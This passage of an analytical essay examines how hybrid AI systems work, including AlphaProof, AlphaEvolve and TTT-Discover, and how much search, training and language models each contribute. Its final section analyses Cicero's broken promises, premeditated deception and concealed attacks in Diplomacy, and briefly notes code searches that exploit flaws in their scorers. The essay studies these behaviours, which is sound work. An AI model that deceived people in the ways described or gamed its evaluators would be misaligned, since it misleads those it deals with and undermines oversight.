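Reinforcement learning then took about 80,000 TPU days. Many copies of the search attempted different statements, and the network trained on the proofs they found. Its policy learned to predict the tactics in those proofs, and its value output learned to predict how many tactics remained. The policy still learned by imitation, like AlphaGeometry's language model, but most of its examples now came from its own search, and one in ten still came from Mathlib.

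The system discarded failed attempts, so the value output learned only from states that led to a proof. It therefore estimates how long a proof would be if one exists, rather than whether one exists.

Solve rates on problems outside the training data rose throughout reinforcement learning and ended far above the level that imitation alone had reached. Hubert and colleagues do not report a version that skipped the language-model stages, so the case for those stages rests on the argument about random strings rather than a measurement.

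### Eighty million statements, some of them wrong

Unlike chess, which always starts from the same position, a theorem prover needs a new theorem for each attempt, and people have written few theorems in Lean. Hubert and colleagues therefore fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to translate ordinary mathematical problems into Lean (auto-formalisation). Training started with about 2,500 problems that experts had translated by hand. As the model improved, a low-compute version of AlphaProof tested whether its translations were equivalent to the experts' versions, and those that passed became new training examples. The model eventually turned about a million problems into about 80 million Lean statements. This took about 100,000 TPU days, more than the reinforcement learning did.

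In tests on 50 Olympiad problems, experts judged only 60% of the translations correct, ranging from 81% in algebra to 33% in combinatorics. These errors hardly matter for training. If "every prime greater than 2 is odd" loses its condition in translation, it becomes "every prime is odd", which is false. AlphaProof can still practise by disproving it, and Lean can check the disproof without anyone knowing the original problem. But a user could receive a verified proof of something they didn't mean to ask.

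A program called the matchmaker, rather than the network, chooses which statements to practise on, following rules set by the designers. Statements that AlphaProof has tried often and proves only some of the time get ten times the priority of those it never solves, and a thousand times the priority of those it always solves. New statements get the same high priority, and difficult statements get longer searches. As AlphaProof improves, it therefore practises on harder statements.

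The matchmaker also chooses at random, with equal probability, whether an attempt should prove or disprove the statement. For a disproof, the environment replaces the goal with its negation. The network's weights stay the same and only its input text changes. This is close to the replacement test described earlier, since the same component works towards opposite results depending on its input. AlphaGo's policy network could not do this, because its goal of winning at Go was never part of its input. AlphaProof's weights hold a general skill at reaching whatever goal appears in the state, along with a fixed preference for short, balanced proofs.

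### From the search into the weights

As training went on, AlphaProof needed less search to solve the same share of problems. The final version solves about 30% of a set of past Olympiad problems with 300 simulations per problem, which at six tactics per simulation means trying at most about 1,800 tactics. Earlier versions could not reach that level even with far more search.

This is amortised optimisation. A long search early in training finds a proof, and the network learns to predict the tactics used in that proof. A later search on a similar problem then finds a proof sooner, because good tactics appear among the first six. This leaves time to search further and find harder proofs for the network to learn from. After many rounds, it no longer makes sense to divide the skill between the search and the network, because the network has learned much of what the search found.

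A skill stored in a network's weights can go out of date. In *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (Wieser, 2025), a thread on a forum for Lean users, Timothy Chow reported that one of AlphaProof's published proofs failed when he ran it. Another user explained that Lean's developers had substantially changed `field_simp`, one of the tactics in the proof. A network whose weights were frozen before the change would keep using the tactic in the old way. The search would discard the steps that no longer worked, but it could find a proof only if the network also produced other steps that did.

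### Training on the problem itself

When a long search fails to solve a problem, AlphaProof uses test-time reinforcement learning, in which it continues training on variants of that problem. Suppose the problem is to prove that *n*³ − *n* is always divisible by 6. The variants might be to prove that it is divisible by 2, that the claim holds for odd *n*, or that *n*⁵ − *n* is always divisible by 30. Solving these could teach the network to factorise such expressions, which is also how to solve the original problem.

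Gemini writes most of the variants, guided by examples from a collection of 791 problems paired with variants. Other programs make systematic changes to the target's assumptions and goals. Promising variants, such as those whose text closely resembles the target, then become starting points for new ones, in up to 15 rounds. This produces hundreds of thousands of variants for each target. AlphaProof tries to prove or disprove the target and its variants, learns from its successes, and stops when it has proved the target.

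Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on 258 past Olympiad problems, leaving out geometry, and on 189 Putnam problems. Experts had translated all of them by hand.

| Method | Average computing per problem | Olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 2 TPU minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search | 12 TPU hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Test-time reinforcement learning | 50 TPU days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
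| Test-time reinforcement learning | 500 TPU days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The result in the last row took 129,000 TPU days of computing across the 258 Olympiad problems, more than AlphaProof's main reinforcement learning did.

The table doesn't show how much of the later improvement came from learning, because the runs with test-time training also used far more computing. Increasing search from 2 minutes to 12 hours, a factor of 360, raised the Olympiad score by 10.5 points, or about 4 points for each tenfold increase. If search had continued to improve at that rate, it would have reached about 52% at 50 TPU days and 56% at 500, only slightly below the actual scores. On the Putnam problems, it would have reached about 48% at 50 TPU days, which is above the actual score, and 53% at 500, which is below it.

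Search might well level off long before that, and Hubert and colleagues say that test-time training often solves problems that additional search cannot. A direct comparison would give plain search the same 50 or 500 TPU days. The final scores are better evidence of learning, because they were measured with only 4,000 simulations per problem. The retrained network could find the proofs in a short search, so the extra computing had improved its weights.

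Neither longer search nor test-time training helped much with combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. AlphaProof's score on Olympiad combinatorics rose from 11% with the shortest search to 14% with the longest, and to 20% after the full test-time training. In number theory it rose from 39% to 61% to 76%. The translator also handled combinatorics worst, so AlphaProof may have had fewer accurately translated problems to practise on. Combinatorics may also be harder to express in Lean.

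Test-time training also lets the network's weights adapt to the target. A different target leads to different variants, and training on those produces different weights. The training process, which Kenton and colleagues count as an agent, is therefore part of the attempt. With search alone, a new target changes only the network's input and where the search goes.

### The 2024 Olympiad

The designers stopped AlphaProof's main training and fixed its settings before the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad published its six problems. AlphaGeometry2 handled the geometry problem, and experts translated the other five into Lean by hand. They first consulted the two judges, who mainly wanted to know whether the system could solve the formal statements. One combinatorics problem was so hard to express in Lean that the experts' first attempts failed. In a side experiment, the automatic translator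 correctly formalised the three problems that AlphaProof later solved, so hand translation was probably not essential to the result.

Four of the five problems asked contestants to find an answer before proving it. Problem 2, for example, asked for all pairs of numbers with a certain property. The only such pair is (1, 1), and the Lean theorem states this answer. In the same forum thread, Oliver Tacmon pointed out that the formal proof does not show how anyone would guess that answer.

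The guesses came from Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could run Python code. It generated 500 candidate answers for each problem that needed one. The designers wanted the right answer to be among them, even if many others were wrong, and it was every time. AlphaProof then spent up to 10 minutes trying to disprove each candidate. This removed 99% of the wrong candidates for Problem 1 and 98% for Problem 2, but only 7% for Problem 6, the hardest problem of the contest. If all but one of the 500 were wrong, about 5 wrong candidates remained for Problem 1, 10 for Problem 2 and 460 for Problem 6. Hubert and colleagues say that AlphaProof rapidly refuted the vast majority of wrong answers, which is true of Problems 1 and 2 but not of Problem 6. They don't explain how they narrowed the choice for Problem 6.

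AlphaProof finally proved all three with test-time reinforcement learning, which took two to three days per problem. It did not solve the two combinatorics problems. Together with AlphaGeometry2's solution, its proofs scored 28 out of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. According to Google DeepMind, 58 of the 609 contestants won gold, and five solved Problem 6.

Human contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours, so the medal comparison favours the machines. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist and one of the two judges, nevertheless called the result "well beyond what automatic theorem provers could do before", as Scientific American reported. He also expected solving times to fall.

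AlphaProof's own choices in this run were narrow. The organisers chose the problems, experts chose the formal statements, and Gemini suggested the answers and many of the practice variants. A procedure fixed in advance determined when AlphaProof tried to refute an answer and when it tried to prove one. Within each attempt, though, AlphaProof could set its own goals, because a tactic can introduce an intermediate claim that then becomes part of what it has to prove. These goals are only means to the theorem, and the search drops them when other routes look shorter. AlphaProof therefore plans in depth and responds to the goal it is given, but has very little autonomy in choosing that goal.

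### When a language model sets the goals

In AlphaProof Nexus, a newer Google DeepMind system, a language model chooses what AlphaProof should prove. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, and Infobae's *AlphaProof Nexus, la nueva IA capaz de resolver problemas matemáticos* (2026) reports that *Science* published the work on 8 October 2026. *OEIS Open* (2026) explains that copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro write proof sketches, which are Lean files with some steps left blank. They revise the sketches using Lean's error messages, and can ask AlphaProof to fill in a particular blank. The run ends when a sketch has no blanks left and passes the final checks.

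Gemini might sketch a proof that reduces a theorem to three claims, prove two of them, and pass the third to AlphaProof. If the third claim is false, AlphaProof may disprove it, and Gemini then needs a different sketch. AlphaProof still tries to prove or disprove the statement it is given, but Gemini now makes the high-level plan.

AlphaProof Nexus solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, two of which had been open for 56 years. It also proved 44 of 492 open conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* describes four versions of the system, and comparing them helps show what each part adds. The simplest uses only Gemini and Lean's feedback. The second adds AlphaProof, the third instead adds an evolutionary search over proof sketches, and the full version adds both.

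The full version solved the nine Erdős problems. Tsoukalas and colleagues later tried the simplest version on them, and it also proved all nine, but at a higher cost on the hardest ones. On these problems, AlphaProof and the evolutionary search made the hardest proofs cheaper but were not needed to find any of them. Tsoukalas and colleagues see this as part of a shift from specialised trained systems to simple loops around more capable language models.

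The comparison covers only problems that the full version had already solved, so we can't tell whether the simplest version would have solved nine of the original 353, or which others it might have solved. It does show that a general language model can now do much of what AlphaProof needed its own reinforcement learning to do, as long as Lean still checks every step.

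## In AlphaEvolve, does evolution or the language model do the work?

AlphaProof's network learns from the proofs it finds, but AlphaEvolve's language models keep the same weights throughout a run. Only the database of programs and the prompts built from it change. Good results could therefore come from the evolutionary procedure that picks programs for the prompts, from abilities the models already had, or from the way people set up the problem. Experiments on similar systems suggest that building on good programs helps on some problems, but that more elaborate evolutionary methods often add little. The model and the problem's set-up can matter more than the details of the search.

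### One cycle

In the loop Novikov and colleagues describe, AlphaEvolve picks a parent program from its database, along with a few others as inspiration, and puts them all into a prompt. A Gemini model then writes an edit to the parent. AlphaEvolve applies the edit, runs the user's evaluation function on the resulting child program, and stores the child with its score. The child may become a parent in a later cycle.

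In one illustration, the program trains a neural network to classify images. The prompt includes an earlier version and the parent, with their accuracies of 79.6% and 86.2%. These scores give the model information about the objective beyond the problem statement. The model proposes a larger network and a training method that discourages large weights. It writes each change as two text blocks, the exact lines to find and their replacements.

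The database combines two older ideas from evolutionary computing. One is to keep the best program of each of several kinds, such as the best short program and the best long one. The other is to evolve several populations separately. Both make it less likely that every program becomes a variation on one early success.

Besides the evaluation function, the user has to supply a starting program, with comments that mark the parts AlphaEvolve may change. The program must run, but it can consist of functions that return constants. Users can also add background knowledge, such as equations or research papers. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, experts spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. They revised the problem in response to early results, a slower process of human revision around the automatic search.

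Evolution can beat independent guessing because it builds on partial success. Suppose the checker in the lock machine reported how many of the three digits were right. A machine that kept its best number and changed one digit at a time would open the lock in at most 28 tries, while random guessing takes 1,000 on average. The advantage disappears if the checker reports only success or failure. It also shrinks if the generator produces the right number within its first few guesses.

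### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, was an evolutionary procedure that paired a pretrained language model with an evaluator (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023, *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*). It evolved a single Python function of up to 10 or 20 lines, and each evaluation had to finish within 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve can edit hundreds of lines in any programming language, and its evaluations can run for hours on many chips.

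Novikov and colleagues also report that FunSearch drew millions of samples from a small model and did not benefit from larger ones, while AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples and does better with stronger models. This suggests that FunSearch relied mainly on the number of attempts, while AlphaEvolve relies more on the quality of each one. By the formula for selecting from independent draws, going from a million draws to a thousand loses 6.9 nats of selection, which better proposals have to make up. This is only a rough guide, since neither system's draws are independent. The two systems also differ in their prompts and in the length of their programs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the model.

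### What AlphaEvolve found

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a procedure for multiplying two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The usual way to multiply two 2×2 matrices takes 8 multiplications, and in 1969 Volker Strassen found a way that takes 7. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so applying his method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49. Procedures with fewer than 49 already existed, but nobody could apply them repeatedly to the blocks of larger matrices. For two 1,024×1,024 matrices, repeating AlphaEvolve's procedure takes about 10% fewer multiplications than repeating Strassen's.

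Gemini edited a program that searched for the 48 steps, rather than writing them out itself. The starting program was a standard numerical optimiser, which adjusts numbers to reduce an error called the loss. Over 15 edits, the models added random noise, changed the optimiser and put new terms in the loss, including a penalty for numbers far from a whole or half number. The evaluation function ran each program from several random starts, then recorded the fewest multiplications the program found and how many starts reached that number. The evolved program therefore had its own objective, the loss, which the language models rewrote, while the user's evaluation function determined whether the changes helped. The prompt also gave the models part of the goal in English, as a request for programs that produce nearly whole numbers.

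AlphaEvolve improved on the best known result for 14 matrix sizes. On a set of more than 50 other mathematical problems, it matched the best known construction in 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. Google has also used some of its programs. A short formula for assigning jobs to machines recovers 0.7% of the company's computing resources on average, and a faster method for dividing up large matrix multiplications cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

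Later runs of AlphaEvolve improved on its first results for some problems. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) compares the first results with those published about six months later. In one problem, AlphaEvolve raised a lower bound from 0.8962 to 0.9610. The paper lists the same Gemini 2.0 models for both results, so a newer model does not seem to explain the improvement. Human advice may explain some of it, since the researchers who ran the later experiments had suggested mathematical techniques to AlphaEvolve.

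### Removing parts of AlphaEvolve

Novikov and colleagues tested altered versions of AlphaEvolve on two problems, matrix multiplication and the kissing number. The kissing number is the largest number of non-overlapping spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve had found an arrangement of 593 spheres, one more than the previous record.

Novikov and colleagues removed evolution by giving the model the same starting program every time. In a second version, tested on the same two problems, they left the problem-specific context out of the prompt. For matrix multiplication, they also tried a single small language model, allowed edits only to the loss function, and switched off a feature that lets the model improve its own instructions. Every change made the results worse, and they conclude that each component contributes significantly. They plot the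 results as curves averaged over three runs and do not state the size of each effect.

These results suggest that neither evolution nor a strong model is enough alone, at least on these problems. Matrix multiplication looks like a favourable case for evolution because the final program needed many edits and the evaluation function could reward partial progress, like the lock checker that counts correct digits.

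The test without context is relevant to where the goal lies, because describing the problem to the model would make no difference if the evaluation function alone directed the search. But the context can include useful equations and techniques as well as a description of the goal, and the experiment does not show which of these helped.

### Two simpler methods

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, asked how much of this machinery is necessary. Google has not released AlphaEvolve's code, so they used ShinkaEvolve, an open system designed to need few samples. It chooses parents by their scores, rejects programs that are too similar to earlier ones, and learns which of several language models to call.

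They compared it with two much simpler methods. Independent sampling asks a language model for many programs from scratch and keeps the best. Sequential sampling generates a batch of programs, picks at random from those that ran successfully, without favouring high scorers, and puts its picks in the next prompt. It repeats this for a few generations. Both methods still use the evaluation function to choose the final answer.

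Each method had a $20 budget for each of nine problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. All used Gemini 2.5 models and the same prompts, which contained little expert advice.

| Problem | Better if | AlphaEvolve (published) | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | lower | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | higher | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
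| Uncertainty inequality | lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap | lower | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences of sets | higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Ratio of largest to smallest distance | lower | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangles | higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
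| Circle packing | higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems and sequential sampling did so on six, with two ties each. Sequential sampling also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published result on four. Outside mathematics, both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten optimisation problems from programming contests, when each method could write 50 programs per problem.

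This is weaker evidence about AlphaEvolve than about ShinkaEvolve, because Gideoni and colleagues could not rerun AlphaEvolve, which probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance. They did run ShinkaEvolve, but only once per problem because the experiments were expensive. On the kissing number problem, none of the three methods they ran got beyond 438 spheres, far short of AlphaEvolve's 593 and the 592 that people had already found. Models often build such an arrangement from scratch rather than extending a known one, and a $20 budget may not be enough to make up for that.

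A single run can also be misleading. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, compared three evolutionary methods with different numbers of runs and different run lengths. On one task, the method that ranked worst after a single run ranked best when they compared each method's top result from forty runs. A different number of ShinkaEvolve runs could therefore change the comparison in either direction.

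#### Changing the problem instead of the search

Gideoni and colleagues found that the set-up could matter more than the choice of method. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing includes expert hints, such as placing larger circles in the centre and using a particular optimisation library. ShinkaEvolve reached its previously published result in all three runs with this prompt, and in one of three with a plain prompt.

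They then rewrote the uncertainty inequality so that programs could search a larger class of functions and optimise them more easily. AlphaEvolve had improved the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and the other three methods had also reached 0.3521. With the new formulation, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached 0.3482, an improvement roughly 20 times as large as AlphaEvolve's. People devised the new formulation, and none of the search methods could have done so, because each takes the formulation as given.

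The quality of the evaluation also limits what any search can do. In another experiment, the methods searched for ways to combine several calls to a language model to answer competition mathematics questions. They tested candidates on so few questions that luck often decided the winner, and accuracy fell by more than 10% on new questions. Asking the model several times and taking the most common answer did better than any design the searches found. When Gideoni and colleagues tested the most promising candidates on more questions, without changing how the model proposed designs, independent sampling found a design about as good as a vote among ten answers.

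### Giving each method the same number of tokens

Comparing methods by the number of programs they generate can favour evolution, because its prompts include earlier programs and so use more tokens. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, measured the difference in 600 runs of three evolutionary methods on five tasks. An independently sampled program, written from the task description alone, took 4,100 to 6,000 tokens, while an evolutionary proposal took 16,000 to 39,000. Independent sampling could therefore make about six times as many attempts with the same number of tokens.

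Oved and colleagues compared the methods again with equal token budgets, after removing programs that exploited faults in the evaluation functions. Evolution beat independent sampling by 5% or less in 11 of the 15 combinations of task and method, and sampling was slightly ahead in one. In the other three, evolution won by 23% to 28%. All three involved the Heilbronn problem, where the goal is to arrange points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three is as large as possible. Oved and colleagues suggest that a good program for this problem leaves room for many further improvements, so continuing to edit it helps. Gideoni and colleagues also found independent sampling clearly behind sequential sampling on Heilbronn, with a score of 0.0334 against 0.0365.

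Evolution is more valuable for breaking records than its small percentage advantage suggests. On circle packing, that advantage was between 1% and 4%, but AlphaEvolve's first record for packing 26 circles beat the previous one by less than 0.1%. A method that is a few per cent behind may therefore be useless to a mathematician who wants a new bound, even if it is good enough for an engineer. Independent sampling had also nearly stopped improving by the end of the comparison, while evolution was still making progress, so a larger budget would probably have widened the gap.

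Some other results are more favourable to evolution. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) describes a search for programs that divide a mobile network's capacity among different services. Each method proposed 64 programs in each of ten runs. Prompting alone gained little after the first few programs, while evolution continued to improve. However, the methods' budgets were matched by number of programs rather than tokens. In *CodeEvolve* (2025), the system of that name beat ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, on six of nine problems with matched budgets. The details of an evolutionary method can therefore matter, although a system's designers are also likely to know best how to tune it.

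The success of independent sampling is evidence that the language model itself supplies some of the goal-directedness. The model writes each sample from the task description, with no feedback from earlier attempts. As with Lean tactics, random text would almost never work, so the model must already be turning a goal stated in words into programs that serve it. The evaluation function still picks the best of several thousand samples, which is a simple kind of search. None of these experiments gave the model and the evaluation function different goals, so they do not show how much the model's own interpretation of the task would still shape the programs if selection favored something else.

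### What happens during a run?

In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) studied the full records of 121 runs of 100 cycles each, covering four evolutionary systems and five language models. On the mathematical tasks, the best program was typically only six edits away from the starting program. Most of the other cycles went into branches that contributed nothing to it.

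The searches also repeated themselves. About 30% of the lines the models added were identical to lines deleted earlier from the same lineage, and the proportion grew during nearly every run. The database stores scores and programs, but a prompt with only a few programs doesn't show the model everything the search has already discarded.

Most edits adjusted numbers, such as an optimiser's step size. Changes to a program's structure or efficiency were rarer but more likely to raise its score. Pelleriti and colleagues tested whether ordinary numerical tuning could replace the later part of a run. They took programs from the middle of mathematical runs and adjusted their settings with Bayesian optimisation, a standard method for tuning numbers in few trials. After 24 evaluations, the tuned program matched or beat the final result of the whole run in 13 of 15 cases. In those 13 cases, the language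 model had already supplied the important structure, and the rest of the improvement required no further evolution or calls to the model.

Pelleriti and colleagues also tested whether the breakthroughs were repeatable by giving a model the exact prompt that had produced each of 36 record-setting programs. The new programs almost always ran but were almost never identical to the originals, and they typically achieved 76% of the original score. The researchers take this to mean that the improvements are broadly reproducible. But in some cases the parent program may already have scored that much, so the figure doesn't show how much of the improvement was reproduced. A breakthrough may depend partly on a lucky sample, which the search keeps by storing the program.

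#### Keeping only the best program

If evolution is useful because it builds on good programs, a much simpler system might do almost as well. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) describes a system that kept only the best program found so far. In each round of the main version, a language model with fixed weights wrote 512 edited versions of that program. If the best of these scored at least as well as the old program, it replaced it. The system had no archive, separate population or rule to encourage variety.

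With a 20-billion-parameter model, this method packed 26 circles with radii summing to 2.635983 in 14 rounds, or about 7,000 samples. AlphaEvolve's first result was 2.635863, but its later result equals this method's to six decimal places. On Erdős's minimum overlap problem, where lower is better, a 24-billion-parameter model reached 0.380898, against AlphaEvolve's 0.380923. On sums and differences of sets, the method reached 1.110, well short of AlphaEvolve's 1.158.

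Beck and colleagues also compared keeping the best program with repeatedly editing the original one, which is close to the version of AlphaEvolve without evolution. Keeping the best program clearly helped on circle packing, made no significant difference on the sets problem, and produced the best single result on the overlap problem. These experiments support Novikov and colleagues' finding that carrying programs forward can help, but they also suggest that one program can be enough. On the overlap problem, results were much worse without the initial solution.

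### Stronger models late in the search

*New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues, May 2026) suggests that different stages of a search may need different models. Bhan and colleagues used OpenEvolve with a reward they designed for the problem. They did not train the language models, despite the word "reinforced" in the title. Their work followed Google DeepMind's recent use of AlphaEvolve to improve the lower bounds on seven Ramsey numbers, which describe how large a network must be before certain patterns become unavoidable.

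A Zarankiewicz number is the answer to a similar question. In the cases they studied, it is the largest number of ones that can be placed in a grid without any three rows and three columns having ones at all nine places where they cross. For an 11×21 grid, they found an arrangement with 116 ones, which matches the known upper limit and so settles that case. They settled two other cases the same way and gave lower bounds for 41 more, at a cost of less than $30 each. They also tried seven cases with known answers and reached the answer in four.

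The search began with a mixture of cheaper models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 3.7. Later phases replaced Sonnet with the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 and used it more often. Bhan and colleagues found that the cheaper models could design a good basic program, but that getting close to the upper limit required stronger ones. This fits AlphaEvolve's ablation with a small model. But Bhan and colleagues did not report a version that kept the cheaper models to the end, so the extra cycles may account for some of the later progress.

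Two of the seven programs that reached a known or newly settled answer did little more than print a finished grid. The reward depended on the grid a program produced, so a program could score well without a general method. Some of the other five repeatedly removed some 1s from the grid and added new 1s wherever the rules allowed.

### Training the proposer on one problem

In all these systems, the model's weights stay fixed while the programs in its prompt change. TTT-Discover, a system by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, also changes the weights, by training the language model with reinforcement learning on the single problem it is trying to solve. AlphaProof's test-time training is similar, but it uses a collection of related statements.

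Each run has 50 training steps. In each step, the system chooses eight earlier solutions and the model makes 64 attempts to improve each one. The system favours solutions that have led to a high score, but can also choose ones it has rarely used. After scoring the 512 attempts, it adjusts the model's weights.

Ordinary reinforcement learning tries to raise the average reward. For a discovery, only the best result matters, so Yuksekgonul and colleagues instead maximise

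*J*<sub>β</sub> = log E[*e*<sup>β*R*</sup>]

for each starting solution, where *R* is the reward and β sets how much weight the highest rewards receive. Suppose one policy always earns a reward of 1, while another earns 2 in one attempt out of ten and 0 otherwise. The first has the higher average, 1 against 0.2. With β = 5, however, the first scores 5.0 and the second 7.7, so training would favour the policy that occasionally does very well. In practice, the system adjusts β as it goes, because no constant value worked well on every task.

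Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested separately how much training and earlier solutions contributed. The task was to write a fast program for a calculation used in AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes. The table gives the running time of the best program in microseconds. The best human entry took 1,371 microseconds.

| | Every attempt starts from scratch | Attempts build on earlier solutions |
|---|---|---|
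| Weights fixed | 5,352 | 2,061 |
| Weights trained during the search | 5,274 | 1,203 |

Building on earlier solutions cut the running time by 61% even without training. Training alone cut it by less than 2%, but by a further 42% when the model could also build on earlier solutions. As with the lock machine's two parts, most of the effect of training depends on the other part. The type of training also mattered. With the usual method of maximising average reward, the best program took 1,986 microseconds, barely better than with no training. These figures come from one task, and more tuning might have improved the weaker versions.

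On Erdős's overlap problem, where lower values are better, the advantage of training is less clear. TTT-Discover reached 0.380876 by training a 120-billion-parameter model. Without training, the same model reached 0.380906 from 25,600 independent samples, which beat AlphaEvolve's 0.380924. Beck and colleagues came closer to TTT-Discover's result, reaching 0.380882 with a related model of only 20 billion parameters. They kept the best program and did not train the model.

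Beck and colleagues also tried training the model's weights by making random changes to them and moving towards those that scored well. On circle packing, this raised the average score but lowered the best one. Rewarding each altered model for the best of its eight answers did not fix this. Their training method was very different from TTT-Discover's, so the two results do not contradict each other, but they show that training on a problem is not always better than searching with a fixed model.

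If someone replaced the evaluation function halfway through a run, TTT-Discover's model, like other trained networks, would still tend to produce solutions suited to the old objective for a while. AlphaEvolve would carry over only the programs in its database. The lag matters little for TTT-Discover, because the trained model has no further use once it has found one good solution.

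## Which part is responsible when a hybrid deceives or games its score?

When a hybrid does what its designers wanted, its behaviour fits both their intentions and the objective they wrote down. Unwanted behaviour shows where the two differ. If Cicero breaks a promise, or a code search returns a useless program with a record score, an investigator can ask which component favoured that outcome. Cicero's broken promises come mainly from its planner. In code search, selection alone can favour a program that exploits the scorer by accident, but some language models also look for flaws in the scorer.

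### Promises that Cicero breaks

Cicero bases each message on the move it intends to make on the current turn, which Bakhtin and colleagues say maximises its honesty. They also had to keep the dialogue model from learning human lies. If a player in the training games promised support and then attacked, labelling the promise with the attack would have taught the model to promise support whenever Cicero planned to attack. They therefore took the labels from a network trained only on situations where a lie detector classified the player as truthful. On a small test set, 97% of these labels matched the content of the message, compared with 77% for a simpler method.

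A message can still be true when Cicero sends it and false by the end of the turn. Suppose Cicero plays France and expects 18% of the score if its fleet leaves the English Channel and 16% if it attacks England. It plans to leave and tells England so. Cicero replans after every message, and it now predicts that England will trust the promise and leave its coast open, which raises the value of an attack to 22%. The promise counts against attacking only because Cicero penalizes moves that people rarely make, and people usually keep their promises. That penalty is too small to cancel a gain of four points. Cicero attacks because it always plays its most recent plan.

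No component planned this sequence. The dialogue model reported the plan accurately, and the planner did not choose the promise in order to create an opening. But the planner gives no value to keeping a promise for its own sake, so it drops the promise when another option has a higher expected value. An offer of help from Germany could also lead it to drop the promise.

Cicero's promises about later turns are based even less on planning. It predicts its own future moves with a model of human play, so when it offers to help England next year, the planner has not calculated whether helping would be worthwhile.

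### Plans that Cicero conceals

Basing messages on real plans also meant that Cicero could reveal an attack to its victim. The value filter reduces this risk. Suppose Cicero is playing France and plans to attack England, and the dialogue model drafts one message that mentions the attack and another that asks about Russia. Cicero predicts that England would defend itself after the first message, which cuts the attack's value from 22% to 15%, and would not change its plans after the second. If the difference is large enough, the filter discards the first message, so England receives only the question about Russia and does not learn of the attack.

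In the paper's supplement, Bakhtin and colleagues say that this filter explicitly chooses messages that influence the other player to Cicero's benefit. They discuss the danger that conversational systems could manipulate people, but note that Cicero's plans concern only a board game. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* cites Cicero as an example of hiding information without an explicit model of the opponent. That description doesn't fit the value filter, which predicts how the recipient would respond to each draft.

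The separate filter promotes honesty by blocking messages that contradict the plan, but it misses some. A false promise that gets through would probably score well in the value filter, because England is easier to attack when it feels reassured.

### Does this count as deception?

Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) disputes this using transcripts of Cicero's games. In one game, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised England help if anyone invaded the North Sea, and once England believed this, it told Germany they were ready to attack. It also agreed to a demilitarised zone with England but soon proposed that Germany attack England. Cicero won that game with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. On another occasion,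 after a ten-minute outage, it told a player it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

Park and colleagues point out that an honest commitment requires a player to mean it when making it and then to keep it. Cicero's design mainly addresses the first requirement. Its promise of a demilitarised zone could have been sincere when made, with the plan changing afterwards.

The North Sea promise is harder to excuse, because Cicero had arranged the invasion with Germany before making it. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception, but Cicero's design allows two other explanations. The dialogue model reads all of Cicero's conversations, so it could have picked up the agreement with Germany and written what human players usually write to a victim. Bakhtin and colleagues note that people rarely state hostile plans openly, so the model had few frank examples to imitate. The invasion may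 also have been meant for a later turn that the planner had not yet considered. The intents behind each message would show whether the planner had already chosen to attack when Cicero made the promise.

The girlfriend story almost certainly came from imitation. An intent contains only moves, so the planner could not have specified an excuse. Park and colleagues suggest that the lie may have helped Cicero by making it seem human, and they attribute it to a goal of winning through trust. The value filter could have favoured the story for that reason only if it predicted that the story would change the other player's orders.

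Much of the dispute is about definitions. Park and colleagues define deception as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. Their definition does not require the system to have beliefs or goals, and the outcome can be as simple as imitating text. Cicero meets this definition if its false statements form a pattern, whichever component produces them. The transcripts show that such statements occur, but not how often. Wongkamjan and colleagues made rough counts of broken commitments and found fewer per message from Cicero than from people. Even with a low rate, Cicero can still betray an ally when it has the most to gain.

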